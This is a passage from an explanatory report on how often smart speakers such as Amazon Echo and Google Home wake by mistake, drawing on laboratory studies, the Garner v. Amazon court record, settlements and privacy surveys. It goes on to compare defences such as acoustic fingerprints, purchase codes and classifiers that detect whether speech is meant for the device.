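Much of the contradiction probably comes from how the teams chose which triggers to count. Suppose that a day of television contains 400 moments that each have a 5% chance of waking a device and 40 that each have a 50% chance (these numbers are invented). Playing the day twice will turn up about 39 of the first kind and 30 of the second, and a team that stops there will conclude that most triggers are unreliable. If it instead replays each of these triggers ten times and drops those that never work again, it will keep about 16 of the 39 and practically all of the 30, so most of the triggers on its list will be fairly reliable even though the device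 is the same.

Unlike the other speakers, the Echo Dots had many triggers that worked in both November rounds but almost stopped working by February. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the devices had adapted to the voices or words they kept hearing. Some decline could be due to chance, because a trigger that happened to work twice will often do worse later, but this should have affected the other brands too. Amazon may instead have updated its wake-word model during those three months.

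Lists of words that "wake Alexa" are therefore misleading. When Dubois and colleagues read aloud the captions of a repeatable trigger, they often failed to set off a device. For *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (2021), Siegert had 76 people record, at home, 89 words and phrases that had woken Amazon devices when a synthetic voice spoke them. Only 150 of the 5,251 recordings, just under 3%, woke an Echo Dot. Recording quality and speaking speed did not explain which ones worked. Intonation partly did, as recordings with more varied pitch were more likely to wake the device. Most of the speakers were not native speakers of English, so the share might differ in an American home.

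Some words other than the wake word repeatedly wake a smart speaker under fixed conditions. *LeakyPick*, a 2020 paper about a device that detects unwanted audio uploads, reports that an Echo Dot reliably reacted to 89 words other than "Alexa" over several rounds of testing. The paper rates 52 of them as phonetically quite distant from "Alexa". A recording that wakes a device once may well wake it again in the same room, but a different person saying the same word usually won't wake it.

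### When the television really says the wake word

Both studies counted only recognition errors, so their totals would not include an Echo that woke to Jim Patton's remark or a Google Home that woke to the Burger King actor. Dubois and colleagues searched the captions from 20 seconds before each activation to 20 seconds after it, and ignored the activation if the exact wake word appeared.

Their series would have produced few such cases anyway. According to the captions, nobody says "Alexa", "Hey Siri", "OK Google" or "Cortana" in the 134 hours. "Echo" and "Amazon" come up four times each, and "Computer" 60 times. Dubois and colleagues report that three of the "Amazons" and 12 of the "Computers" woke a device, but none of the "Echoes" did. They take this as evidence that manufacturers try to ignore a wake word spoken out of context. The model may also be better at recognising the word when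 a person calls it out to a device than when an actor says it mid-sentence. An overheard wake word often fails to wake anything, which may be one reason Patton's remark seems to have affected only a handful of homes.

The other study allows a better comparison because Schönherr and colleagues separately counted the times somebody really said the wake word. The share in the table is that count divided by the sum of both counts.

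| Wake word | Material | False wakes | Wake word spoken | Share spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | News, 96 hours | 12 | 62 | 84% |
| Alexa | News, 96 hours | 22 | 5 | 19% |
| Amazon | Series, 120 hours | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Alexa | Series, 120 hours | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| Computer | Series, 120 hours | 31 | 6 | 16% |
| Computer | *Wall Street Journal* texts, 24 hours | 7 | 27 | 79% |

The two news rows show how much the balance between the two kinds of failure depends on the wake word. "Amazon" is the name of both a company and a rainforest. The newscasts date from August to October 2019, when the rainforest was burning. Of the 62 mentions of "Amazon", 49 refer to the company and 13 to the fires. "Alexa" is much rarer in the news, and four of its five mentions came from a single network, so its 19% is a rough figure.

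A perfect word detector would have removed 22 of the 27 cases for "Alexa" but only 12 of the 74 for "Amazon". The engineers who warned Jeff Bezos against "Amazon" as a wake word were thinking of advertisements, but the word also came up on the evening news about twice every three hours, often enough to justify the warning.

The same word can also be harmless in one kind of programme and troublesome in another. In the drama and comedy series, the word "Amazon" came up only twice. The high share for "Computer" in the last row comes from an old *Wall Street Journal* article about IBM that somebody read aloud for a speech collection in 1993. A share from one set of recordings therefore can't be applied to television in general.

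Schönherr and colleagues describe the 62 as the number of times the wake word was spoken, but do not state outright that the device woke each time. Their method suggests that it did, because the reviewers looked only at moments when a light had come on. If the device ignored some of those mentions, however, overheard wake words would make up a smaller share of actual wakes. The share would fall from 84% to about half if only one mention in five had woken the device, as with "Computer" in the other study, or to 79% if three in four had, as Dubois and colleagues saw for "Amazon".

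An overheard wake word does not always lead to an unwanted action, either. A newsreader who says that Amazon has opened a warehouse wakes the device but gives it nothing to do. Neither team counted how many activations led to a purchase, a message or a song. Taking a broadcast literally causes trouble only if the words after the wake word also resemble a request, as they did in the dollhouse report, and the experiments do not show how often that happens on television.

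### Newer devices

Both experiments used devices and software from 2019 and 2020, and no one appears to have repeated either in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is by Kim and colleagues, who built a system that tries to recognise speech meant for a device. Its false-trigger rate was 2.1% under ordinary conditions and 7.8% with a television on. The system is a research design rather than a speaker on sale, and its percentage rates can't be converted into false wakes per hour. But the increase suggests that television is still a difficult background for newer methods.

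Other recent work uses recordings that assistants made in use. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) uses 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which human annotators labelled 1,309 as unintentional. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examines utterances that a mobile assistant could not handle, and classifies about 71% of the distinct utterances as unintended activations, often with background speech. Neither figure shows how often an assistant wakes by mistake. The second study covers only failed requests and counts each distinct utterance once, however often it occurred.

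## What court records, reviewers and users show about devices in homes

A speaker tested in a soundproof chamber is exposed to far more television than most speakers in homes, so the laboratory counts don't measure how often an ordinary device wakes by mistake. The best figures for homes come from a lawsuit in which the court made Amazon hand over internal documents.

### One error in a million decisions

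In *Garner v. Amazon*, which began in Seattle in 2021, Alexa users accuse the company of secretly recording their private conversations. The court ordered Amazon to turn over potentially millions of documents, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a summary by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms representing the users. On 31 March 2026, Judge Robert Lasnik ruled on Amazon's request for judgment without a trial. According to his *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026), the users pointed to evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's introduction, an average of one to three per device per month.

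A footnote to the order gives two more numbers. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether to wake, and about one decision in a million produces a false wake. Multiplying them gives

2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes per device per month,

which is within the range of one to three. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the device makes nearly one decision a second, day and night. That is how an error rate that sounds negligible can still produce a false wake every 12 or 13 days. Within Amazon, people described false wakes as "exceedingly rare", but the company decided against calling them even "very rare" in public, because most owners would eventually experience one.

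Both rates probably come from Amazon's own data, and one may have been calculated from the other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The total of "hundreds of millions" of false wakes fits less well. Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If only ten million of them were in use and each woke by mistake once a month, there would be 120 million false wakes a year and more than a billion in nine years. The total must therefore be a very cautious minimum, or cover only some of the devices or some of the false wakes.

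Lasnik did not find that any of these figures were correct. On a motion like Amazon's, the judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Still, the users had an incentive to present a high rate, so they presumably found no rate higher than one to three a month in Amazon's documents.

### Why the laboratory rates are higher

A household with the television on for four hours a day hears 120 hours of it in a month. Schönherr and colleagues played 120 hours of television series twice to an "Alexa" Echo Dot and counted 31 false wakes. A month of such viewing would therefore produce between 16 and 31 false wakes, about half of which would also pass the cloud check.

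| | False wakes per month |
|---|---|
| Average Alexa device, from the evidence in *Garner* | 1 to 3 |
| "Alexa" Echo Dot, four hours of series a day | 16 to 31 |
| The same, counting only those that pass the cloud check | 8 to 16 |

Most of the gap probably comes from how much speech the devices pick up. At the laboratory rate, 9 to 19 hours of television a month, or roughly 20 to 40 minutes a day, would cause 2.4 false wakes on an Echo. A speaker in a bedroom or hallway may not pick up much more than that at close range. Amazon's average also includes nights, holidays and empty houses.

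The wake word also affects how often a device wakes. The table uses "Alexa", presumably the most common choice in homes. The older Echo Dot that was set to "Echo" in Boston would have woken 24 to 48 times in the same 120 hours. The evidence in the order is also undated. If it reflects newer software than the experimenters tested, some of the difference may be real improvement.

The experimenters and Amazon also counted false wakes from different evidence. The experimenters watched for the light and knew what was playing, while Amazon has only the sound that a device uploads. Amazon can easily count the false wakes that the cloud check rejects, but when a sound passes that check, the recording looks like an ordinary request until a person or a later program checks it. A company's count could therefore miss many of the false wakes that matter most, those in which the device goes on to process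 what people say. The order does not explain how Amazon identified the ones it counted.

The term "false wake" may also cover different things. Lasnik wrote that Amazon's explanation of false wakes would lead customers to expect them daily if somebody in the household "happens to be named Alexa or to drive a Lexus". Waking to "Lexus" is a recognition error, but an Echo that wakes when someone calls a person named Alexa has detected an overheard wake word, which both research teams would have excluded. If Amazon's figures include such cases, the rate of recognition errors alone is lower than one to three, and the gap between it and the laboratory rate is wider.

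### What the judge dismissed

The case has two groups of plaintiffs, people who registered an Alexa device themselves and people who live with a device that somebody else registered. In July 2025 Lasnik allowed the people who had registered a device to sue as a nationwide class under Washington State's consumer protection law. The March 2026 order dismissed that claim.

Lasnik reasoned that Amazon had told customers during registration that false wakes could occur, and had never given them a misleading figure for how often. He assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon's statements about keeping, reviewing and using the recordings, and about deleting them on request, had been misleading for a time, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read those statements. None of them claimed to have tried to delete a recording, and Amazon showed that no human had reviewed the false-wake recordings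 from their accounts.

The unregistered users did better with their wiretapping claims, at least for false wakes. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) summarises the distinction. When somebody deliberately speaks to Alexa, Amazon is a party to the communication, so recording it does not break the federal wiretap law. That reasoning does not cover two people talking to each other in a kitchen, because neither is talking to Amazon. The legal question is much the same as the second of the four, whether the speaker was addressing the device.

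Amazon argued that it had not intercepted such conversations intentionally. Lasnik answered that the company had sold recording devices for people's homes while knowing that about one recording in 100 came from a false wake. He left a jury or other fact finder to decide whether that made the interceptions intentional. Amazon also argued that many of the recordings were too short or garbled to count as private conversations. Lasnik saw some merit in this but said someone would have to review them one by one.

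Three people's claims survived, under federal law and the laws of Washington, Florida and Maryland. The Washington claim covers only recordings made before the lawsuit, because the plaintiff's suit showed that she knew about false wakes and she kept living with the device. The three are suing individually because Lasnik had refused to let the unregistered users sue as a class.

The registered users asked Lasnik in April to reinstate their claim. They argued that the court had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*). Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's running list of news about the case, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Lasnik does not appear to have ruled on the request.

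### Two settlements

In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a class action over false wakes, which it calls "false accepts". Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users had objected to receiving advertisements after the assistant mistook their words for its wake phrase. The settlement covers people who have bought Google devices or been subject to false accepts since 18 May 2016.

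Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement final approval on 13 October 2026, after a hearing on 1 October. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers of the devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, while people whose conversations Google recorded by mistake can expect only $2 to $10. The gap is probably because Freeman had earlier let only the buyers proceed as a class and had refused to certify one for users with recordings from a false accept.

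Apple reached a similar settlement of $95 million with smartphone users in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal.

Neither settlement is an admission of fault. Google denied wrongdoing and said it was settling to avoid the risk and cost of continuing the case. The settlements also don't establish how often the assistants woke by mistake, and one footnote in the *Garner* order contains more information about false wakes than both of them. The 1.49 million claims don't measure false accepts, because a person could qualify just by having bought a device. Apple's larger payment doesn't show that Siri woke by mistake more often than Google Assistant, because the amount of a settlement depends on how many people might claim, which laws apply and how each side rates its chances at trial.

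### The recordings that reached a Belgian broadcaster

Lasnik's figure of one recording in 100 is far below what outsiders have found by listening to stored recordings. In July 2019 the Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS reported on more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings it had heard. Someone who worked for a Google subcontractor had also shown its reporters the system in which reviewers transcribe what people say to train the speech recognition.

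VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* reports that nobody had said "Okay Google" in 153 of the recordings. These included bedroom conversations, parents talking with their children, furious rows and professional phone calls. Google had removed the users' names, but people said enough about themselves that the reporters could find several of them and play them the recordings. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. Lerman (2019), in *Human workers can listen to Google Assistant recordings*, reported that Google had confirmed the leak of some of its Dutch-language recordings.

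The 153 accidental recordings make up at most about 15% of those that VRT NWS heard, but false wakes were probably much less common among Google's other recordings. VRT NWS explains that Google passes commands to reviewers when its software has difficulty analysing them, and the software would have difficulty with a snatch of a quarrel that makes no sense as a command. Google said that its reviewers judged only about 0.2% of all recordings. Some of the accidental recordings came from people who had pressed the wrong button on a phone, which better wake-word detection would not have prevented.

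Google stopped the reviews in Europe soon after the report, according to VRT NWS's *VRT News probe*, while a regulator in Hamburg was taking steps to make it stop.

### What owners heard in their own recordings

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, avoided most of this selection by drawing recordings at random. In February 2019 they recruited 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers, who installed a browser extension that played each of them five of their own stored recordings. For each recording, it asked who was speaking and whether the device had recorded by accident. The researchers never had access to the recordings. Owners have an advantage over outside reviewers because they will often remember the occasion or at least recognise the voices.

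The owners said that 1.72% of the recordings were of television, music or other recorded sound, and that 2.93% were just noise. In 6.33% of the others, the speaker was not talking to the device. If everyone judged five recordings, this comes to 10, 17 and 35 recordings, or 62 out of 580 (just under 11%). The assistant had apparently treated these 62 as real requests, since the extension had already removed the recordings that the assistant had marked as invalid.

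If the figure in the *Garner* order applied to these speakers, about six of the 580 recordings would have been accidental. Malkin and colleagues' count is higher partly because they asked whether the speaker was addressing the device, not whether anybody had said the wake word, so it includes overheard wake words. One owner had a friend called Alexa, whose visits led the Echo to treat conversation as commands. But the 17 recordings of noise alone are nearly three times the total implied by the order's figure, and few of them are likely to have contained a clear "Alexa". Nearly a third of the owners had Google speakers, to which Amazon's figure does not apply, and the software has changed since 2019. Amazon's count may also leave out many of the false wakes that both of its models failed to detect.

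The typical owner in the survey had 1,850 stored interactions after 14 months with the speaker, or about 130 a month. If 11% were unintended, that is roughly 14 a month. This is much closer to the laboratory results, which suggest 8 to 16 false wakes a month that pass the cloud check, than to Amazon's figure of one to three. Some of the agreement with the laboratory results must be luck, because one account can cover several speakers and the 14 include overheard wake words. Still, the comparison is a reason to treat Amazon's average as a low estimate, at least for homes in 2019.

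The sample was small, and Malkin and colleagues do not claim that it represents all owners. They recruited people through a website for paid online tasks, and those most worried about privacy may have refused to install the extension. About a third of the recordings were of somebody else in the household, and owners judging them may not always have known whom that person was talking to.

The survey also helps explain why so few unwanted recordings lead to complaints. More than half of the owners did not know they could look up their past interactions, and of the 51 who did know, only about three checked them regularly. Yet 28.3% of all owners said they had had privacy concerns about their speaker, often because of accidental activations, so people evidently notice some of the times the light comes on.

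### What happened after the recording

These sources count recordings and seldom show what the device did next. The figures in the *Garner* order do not separate a false wake that ended after two seconds from one that played a song or sent a message. VRT NWS described what people had said, but not how the assistant had responded. Malkin and colleagues sorted recordings by the kind of request. People asked for music or other audio in 14.0% of them and operated a connected device in the home in 6.57%. But these shares are for the whole sample, so they do not show how many of the 62 unintended recordings switched something on. These sources therefore give no rate for homes to compare with the Portland recording.

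A count of accidental recordings also leaves out failures that start with a real request. The girl who asked Alexa for a challenge and Brooke Neitzel, who ordered a dollhouse, were both addressing the device, so their recordings would count as intentional in a survey like this one.

Owners' histories could supply some of the missing information, because they can include the assistant's answer as well as the request, as Livdahl's screenshot did. Researchers could ask owners whether they had wanted the device to do what it did. They would need far more than 580 recordings, though, since a sample of that size contains only about 60 unintended ones and perhaps no purchases or messages among them.

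## How well the defences work

Cloud verification catches many false wakes, but it mainly checks for the wake word, so it does little when an actor really says "Alexa". To handle such cases, manufacturers fingerprint known recordings, ask for a confirmation or a code before a purchase, and use classifiers to estimate whether somebody is talking to the device. The classifiers matter most in the newest assistants, which accept some requests without a wake word.

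### Acoustic fingerprints

Amazon was working on the problem of broadcasts before it launched the Echo. *Why Your Echo Won't Perk Up During Amazon's Super Bowl Ad* (Stone, 2018) describes an Amazon patent from September 2014 that proposes two solutions. Amazon could send devices a snippet of a commercial before it aired so that they would recognise it, or add an inaudible signal to the commercial that instructs devices to ignore the wake word.

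Amazon may have tried a version of the inaudible signal. A Reddit user found that Alexa commercials were unusually weak between 3,000 and 6,000 hertz. After removing those frequencies from a recording of "Alexa", the user reported that an Echo next to the loudspeakers did not wake. This would fit Amazon's statement to the British regulator that it marked its advertisements. However, some of the hiss in the middle of "Alexa" lies in that range, so the filter may have damaged the word too much for the detector to recognise it. Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* checked the ten "Alexas" in Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl commercial and found no sign of this technique.

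Amazon's public explanations are about fingerprints. Its method follows an algorithm that Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker published in 2002, according to VentureBeat. The software cuts the sound into short, overlapping time windows and measures the energy in a series of frequency bands in each window. It then takes two neighbouring bands in two neighbouring windows and reduces these four numbers to a single bit. In the usual form of the algorithm, the rule is

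bit = 1 if (E(t, b) − E(t, b+1)) − (E(t−1, b) − E(t−1, b+1)) > 0, and otherwise 0,

where E(t, b) is the logarithm of the energy in band b during window t. Say that the two bands measure 7 and 4 in one window and 8 and 3 in the next. The difference between them grows from 3 to 5, so the bit is 1. If somebody turns up the television, all four logarithms rise by about the same amount, and the bit stays the same. A fingerprint is a long string of such bits. Two recordings match if few enough of their bits differ, which leaves some room for echoes and background noise.

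Amazon compares fingerprints in three places. The first is the speaker itself, which should not wake if it finds a match. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart held only 50 fingerprints, because its processor could not handle more. Amazon sent about 40 new ones each week, mostly of its own current advertisements, though nine from 2017 were still there in May 2020.

Amazon's servers make the second comparison, using a larger collection and, where useful, the sound that follows the wake word. By then the device has woken, so the servers can only turn it off again quickly.

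The third comparison is for broadcasts that Amazon did not know about in advance. The servers compare each request with a fraction of the others that arrive at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system treats it as a possible broadcast and examines it more closely. Amazon also keeps a small store of these matches to catch later repeats. *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking*, in Popular Science, describes a reporter's test with a clip of the comedian Stephen Colbert telling Alexa to buy 20 bundles of paper towels. The reporter's Echo Dot woke briefly and then turned off. Apple and Google would not tell the magazine how they deal with the problem.

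### The figure of 80 to 90 percent

In a post of 2 February 2018, which Language Log quotes, Amazon wrote that its live comparison would keep "as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices" from responding to an unexpected broadcast. A year later VentureBeat gave the same range for Amazon's fingerprinting methods together. Amazon did not explain how it measured this, and "as many as" suggests that the range describes a good result rather than an average one. Even at that rate, a broadcast that would otherwise wake a million Echoes would get a response from 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

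The live comparison also depends on the size of the audience. If Amazon compared each request with a tenth of the others (an invented figure) and 1,000 Echoes woke to the same sentence, each request would almost certainly match at least two others. The chance would fall to about 58% with 20 Echoes and about 5% with five. A remark on a local morning show, such as Patton's, is therefore the hardest kind of broadcast to catch this way. Streaming is also difficult because viewers reach the same line at different times, so only the stored matches can help.

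Fingerprints can also match the wrong audio. Schönherr and colleagues saw their Echo report matches with commercials that were not in its database. Such a false match could make the device ignore a real request, but they don't say whether this ever happened or how often false matches occurred. They also found that the Echo regularly uploaded a record of its matches, which Amazon could use to work out what a household watches.

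A fingerprint identifies a particular recording, not the words in it. It works well against a wake word in a commercial that Amazon has on file, and it may also help against false wakes from a popular broadcast, since "election" in a presidential debate would wake many devices at once. It can't prevent false wakes from a conversation in a kitchen, and it is easy to evade deliberately, as Burger King did by changing its commercial's soundtrack after Google blocked the first version.

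Amazon has also worked on a more general method, which tries to recognise when a sound comes from a television. It uses the sound's frequencies and the slightly different times at which the sound reaches an Echo's microphones, because people, unlike televisions, move around. VentureBeat reports that a system trained on 311 hours of volunteers' recordings improved Alexa's recognition of media sound by 8 to 37 percent, depending on the kind of sound. The method needs no advance copy of the programme, but it would presumably have more trouble distinguishing a television from a person who sits still.

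### Voice profiles

A speaker that responded only to its owner's voice would have ignored Patton and the Burger King actor. The companies can tell voices apart, but they use this ability to personalise answers, not to decide whether the speaker should wake. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that Alexa builds an acoustic model of a customer's voice from recordings and uses it, for example, to call the customer by name. Schönherr and colleagues describe how someone without a profile counts as a guest and gets no personal results.

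A stricter rule would stop guests from setting a timer, and might stop an owner with a bad cold too. It also would not have helped the couple in Portland, whose Echo misheard their own voices.

Google's Continued Conversation feature lets people ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Google". On the older Google Assistant, Google enables it separately for each person and requires a voice that matches their profile. On Gemini for Home, the newer assistant built on a large language model, it works for everyone once one person turns it on. Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* lists this as an improvement and specifically mentions guests. The change is more convenient, but it removes a check that would have kept out most voices on television.

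### Confirmations and purchase codes

Confirmations and codes limit what can happen after a false wake or misunderstanding, but they do not prevent either. Voice purchasing is still on by default, according to Amazon. Owners can require a spoken code, turn purchasing off entirely, or turn it off just in "kid skills", which are add-ons for children under 13. By default, purchases from Amazon through those add-ons need the owner's approval. Alexa's children's mode does not allow voice purchases from Amazon.

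Nobody seems to have published a test of how many unwanted orders these settings prevent, so the evidence comes from the cases. The required "yes" probably explains why no completed order from San Diego ever turned up. It did not stop Brooke Neitzel, who wanted the dollhouse and by her own account said yes. Amazon says the Echo in Portland asked for confirmation and misheard part of the conversation as "right". Spoken confirmation therefore works fairly well against television broadcasts, which rarely include a reply to the device's question, but poorly against a child who wants something or people who keep talking because they have not heard the question.

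A four-digit code is much harder to supply by accident. Even if stray speech sounded like four digits, only one combination in 10,000 would be right. The code is also the only one of these defences that requires evidence that the speaker is entitled to give the command, though the evidence is weak because the owner has to say the code aloud and a child in the room can remember it.

Both checks mainly protect against unwanted spending, and they don't prevent all of it. Amazon warns that the purchase settings may not cover add-ons that a customer pays directly. Customers can get a refund for an accidental purchase of digital content, but only if they notice it and ask within seven days.

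### Working out whom somebody is talking to

Device-directed speech detection tries to answer the second of the four questions, whether the speaker was addressing the device. In *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (2018), Mallidi, Maas and colleagues describe a classifier they built at Amazon, partly to reject unintended requests and partly to allow follow-up requests without a wake word. The classifier uses three kinds of evidence.

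The first is the sound, which a neural network processes as the energy in 64 frequency bands, measured every hundredth of a second. People often speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to a device than to each other, as Kim and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

The second cue is the wording. Requests tend to be short and similar to each other, such as "play popular music". Conversation between people is looser, and the recogniser often transcribes it as nonsense. Looking for the device's name is not enough, since one of the Amazon examples of speech not meant for the device begins "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now".

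The third is the speech recogniser's uncertainty. The classifier uses 18 measures of this, including the number of alternative words at each point. Speech that is not a request usually fits the recogniser's models less well, so the uncertainty is higher.

Mallidi and colleagues trained the system on 350,000 utterances and tested it on another 50,000, of which 38,000 were meant for the device. They report equal error rates, meaning the error rate when the detector is set so that the percentage of unintended speech it accepts equals the percentage of intended speech it rejects.

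| Evidence used | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Wording only | 20.1% |
| Sound only | 10.9% |
| Recogniser's doubt only | 9.3% |
| Sound and wording | 8.6% |
| Sound and recogniser's doubt | 6.5% |
| All three | 5.2% |

The wording was the weakest evidence by itself, but adding it to the other two kinds still improved the results. Gillespie, Konstantakopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Device Directedness Classification of Utterances with Semantic Lexical Features*, found a similar benefit for follow-up requests. Their system combined a simple measure of the sound with information about the meaning of the words, and its equal error rate was 14% lower, in relative terms, than a system that used sound alone.

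The 5.2% figure is an average over all sorts of background speech, and the lines that caused trouble on television are probably harder than average to classify. "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food" is worded exactly like a request, and an actor in a commercial pronounces it clearly, so the recogniser's confidence should be high. Only the sound is left to distinguish it from a real request. Even a perfect detector would have accepted the Burger King actor's question, Brooke's order and the request that led to the penny challenge answer, because all three speakers were addressing the device.

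### What earlier speech adds

For an ambiguous request such as "do it again", the best clue to who is being addressed is what happened just before. The Selective Attention System, which Kim and colleagues published in 2026, uses this kind of context. It runs on the device before any speech is transcribed, so it has no access to the words.

The system first uses several microphones to suppress sound from other directions. A small neural network then scores how likely the utterance is to be meant for the device. Finally, another network uses the scores and timing of the last eight seconds to set a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the current score. The multiplier stays near 1 if somebody has just been talking to the device and falls towards 0 if people have been talking to each other. A multiplier of 0.4 would reduce a score of 0.9 to 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.70. Looking back more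 than about 12 seconds made the results worse.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices, with one to four people present. The sound-only version found 83% of the utterances meant for the device, and 89% of the utterances it accepted were meant for it. Adding a camera to follow people's gaze and posture raised these figures to 93% and 97%. The camera helped most when there were four people in a noisy room.

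The camera version's F1 score, which combines those two percentages into one number, fell from 0.95 to 0.57 without the eight seconds of history. This drop probably exaggerates how much context matters in an ordinary home, because Kim and colleagues chose recordings with many ambiguous utterances. But context also helped in a study they cite by Rudovic and colleagues, where information about the previous request reduced false alarms in follow-up conversation by 20 to 40%.

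Television was the most common cause of false triggers. Characters ask each other direct questions, such as "What did you say?", in much the same tone people use with a device.

### One model for everything

In *SELMA*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Apple, replaced several separate programs with one language model that accepts sound as well as text. They ask the model in writing, for example, what the person says and whether it is directed at a virtual assistant. The model transcribes the speech and then answers yes or no, and the probability of "yes" serves as the score.

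On about 36,000 test recordings, Apple's SELMA had an equal error rate of 7.78% at telling whether speech was meant for the assistant, compared with 10.00% for the best earlier system in the same comparison. Apple and Amazon used different recordings, and Apple's may well have been harder, so this result does not show that SELMA is worse than Amazon's 2018 classifier.

SELMA had an equal error rate of only 0.12% at detecting the trigger phrase, but its error rate at identifying the addressee was about 65 times as high. The test recordings for the two tasks differ, but the gap suggests that recognising a wake word is now far easier than working out whom somebody is talking to. Without special training, the large general-purpose model that the team started from had an error rate of 51.7% on the addressee, about the same as chance.

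### Ten lines of television and 300 requests

An equal error rate of 5.2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how much speech of each kind reaches the detector. Suppose that in some period a household's speaker picks up 10 utterances from the television that could pass as requests, and 300 real requests. On average,

10 × 0.052 = 0.52 television utterances get through, and

300 × 0.052 = 15.6 real requests are refused.

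If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten television lines gets through is 1 − 0.948¹⁰, or about 41%. Meanwhile, the family has to repeat itself about 16 times, which is about 30 refused requests for every television line that gets through. Most people would find that a poor trade-off, so a manufacturer would probably choose a more lenient threshold. Since April 2020, Google has let owners make a similar choice for the wake word by adjusting how readily the speaker responds.

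The next table gives the same calculation for the newer systems. Each row shows what a published result would mean in a home. The tests used different recordings, so the table doesn't show which system is best.

| System and setting | Unwanted utterances let through, of 10 | Real requests refused, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mallidi and colleagues, equal error rate | 0.5 | 16 |
| Wagner and colleagues, equal error rate | 0.8 | 23 |
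| Kim and colleagues, television on, threshold 0.70 | 0.8 | 21 |
| Kim and colleagues, television on, threshold 0.82 | 0.3 | 39 |
| *Not All Speech Is Intent*, threshold 0.90 | 5.9 | 20 |

The two rows for Kim and colleagues appear to describe the version with a camera, and the refusals are counted across all their recordings, not just those with a television on. Raising the threshold more than halves the number of television lines that get through but nearly doubles the refusals.

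The last row looks much worse because the task is harder. *Not All Speech Is Intent* describes a Samsung system for activations that have already passed the earlier checks and produced a sensible transcript. The system uses a language model to judge whether the user meant to give a command. If the user says "stop" or ignores the reply, the system stores a description of the circumstances, such as the background noise and the speed of the speech, and gives it to the model the next time.

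With this memory, the system stopped 40.7% of unintended activations, up from 25.4%. The share of real requests it blocked fell from 10.9% to 6.5% for recordings with noise or other problems, and from 3% to 2% for clean ones. Some of the test recordings had also been used to build the memory, so the improvement may be smaller for new recordings. In a separate test on 180 recordings that the model had got wrong without the memory, the system got about 54% right. Users' reactions are ambiguous evidence, because somebody who says nothing after a reply may be annoyed or satisfied.

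Even with the memory, about six in ten unintended activations got through. Once the easy cases are filtered out, the rest look and sound a lot like real requests.

### Assistants that keep listening

The wake word is a crude test of whom somebody is talking to, but for a device that listens all day, it is still hard to replace with even a good detector. Kim and colleagues assume that a smart speaker in a busy home picks up about 100 stretches of speech an hour, eight of them meant for it. At their ordinary false-trigger rate of 2.1%, the other 92 would cause 1.9 unwanted responses an hour, and at the 7.8% they measured with a television on, about seven. By comparison, the "Alexa" Echo Dot in the experiment by Schönherr and colleagues woke by mistake only about once every four to eight hours of television.

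As a compromise, current assistants need a wake word to start a conversation but then accept follow-up requests without one for a short time. Amazon says it switches on this Follow Up Mode automatically on compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, its assistant based on large language models. The mode stays on if the customer later leaves Alexa+, unless they turn it off. A light or other visual sign shows when the device will accept a request. According to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*, some Echo Shows, which have screens and cameras, also let a person interrupt Alexa without the wake word if they are in view and facing the screen. The direction of a person's face is a sensible clue to whom they are addressing, and a voice on television can't provide it.

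Amazon admits that Follow Up Mode makes mistakes, and gives the example of a person who asks Alexa a question and, after the answer, starts speaking to someone else in the room. The Portland conversation went wrong in a similar way after the Echo asked "To whom?" Follow Up Mode can reopen the microphone after ordinary replies too, presumably including a reply to a false wake.

Android Authority's *Google finally fixes one of the biggest reasons to resist upgrading* (2026) reports that Google introduced Continued Conversation for Gemini for Home in April 2026. Unlike Amazon, Google leaves the feature off until someone in the household turns it on. The speaker then listens for about ten seconds after each reply and can act on what it picks up, for example by setting an alarm or controlling the lights. The microphone does not reopen during phone calls, while an alarm is going off, or when the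 speaker is playing or controlling media. Google tells users that if they start talking to someone else, the assistant "will know your conversation is over", a much more confident claim than Amazon makes about the same situation.

In its announcement, Google promised better detection of "side-talk" (household chatter that is not a command) but gave no error rate. According to Android Authority, a later update was supposed to reduce accidental activations and ignore background speech better. It also made "Stop" and "No thanks" end the conversation more quickly.

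Google has a safer design for longer conversations. In Gemini Live, a mode for open-ended chat, the speaker listens for up to 15 seconds after a reply, but it can't set alarms, change the calendar or switch on lights. For any of those, the user has to say "Hey Google" again. A misheard remark can therefore disrupt the chat but can't trigger those actions.

### Tests of staying silent

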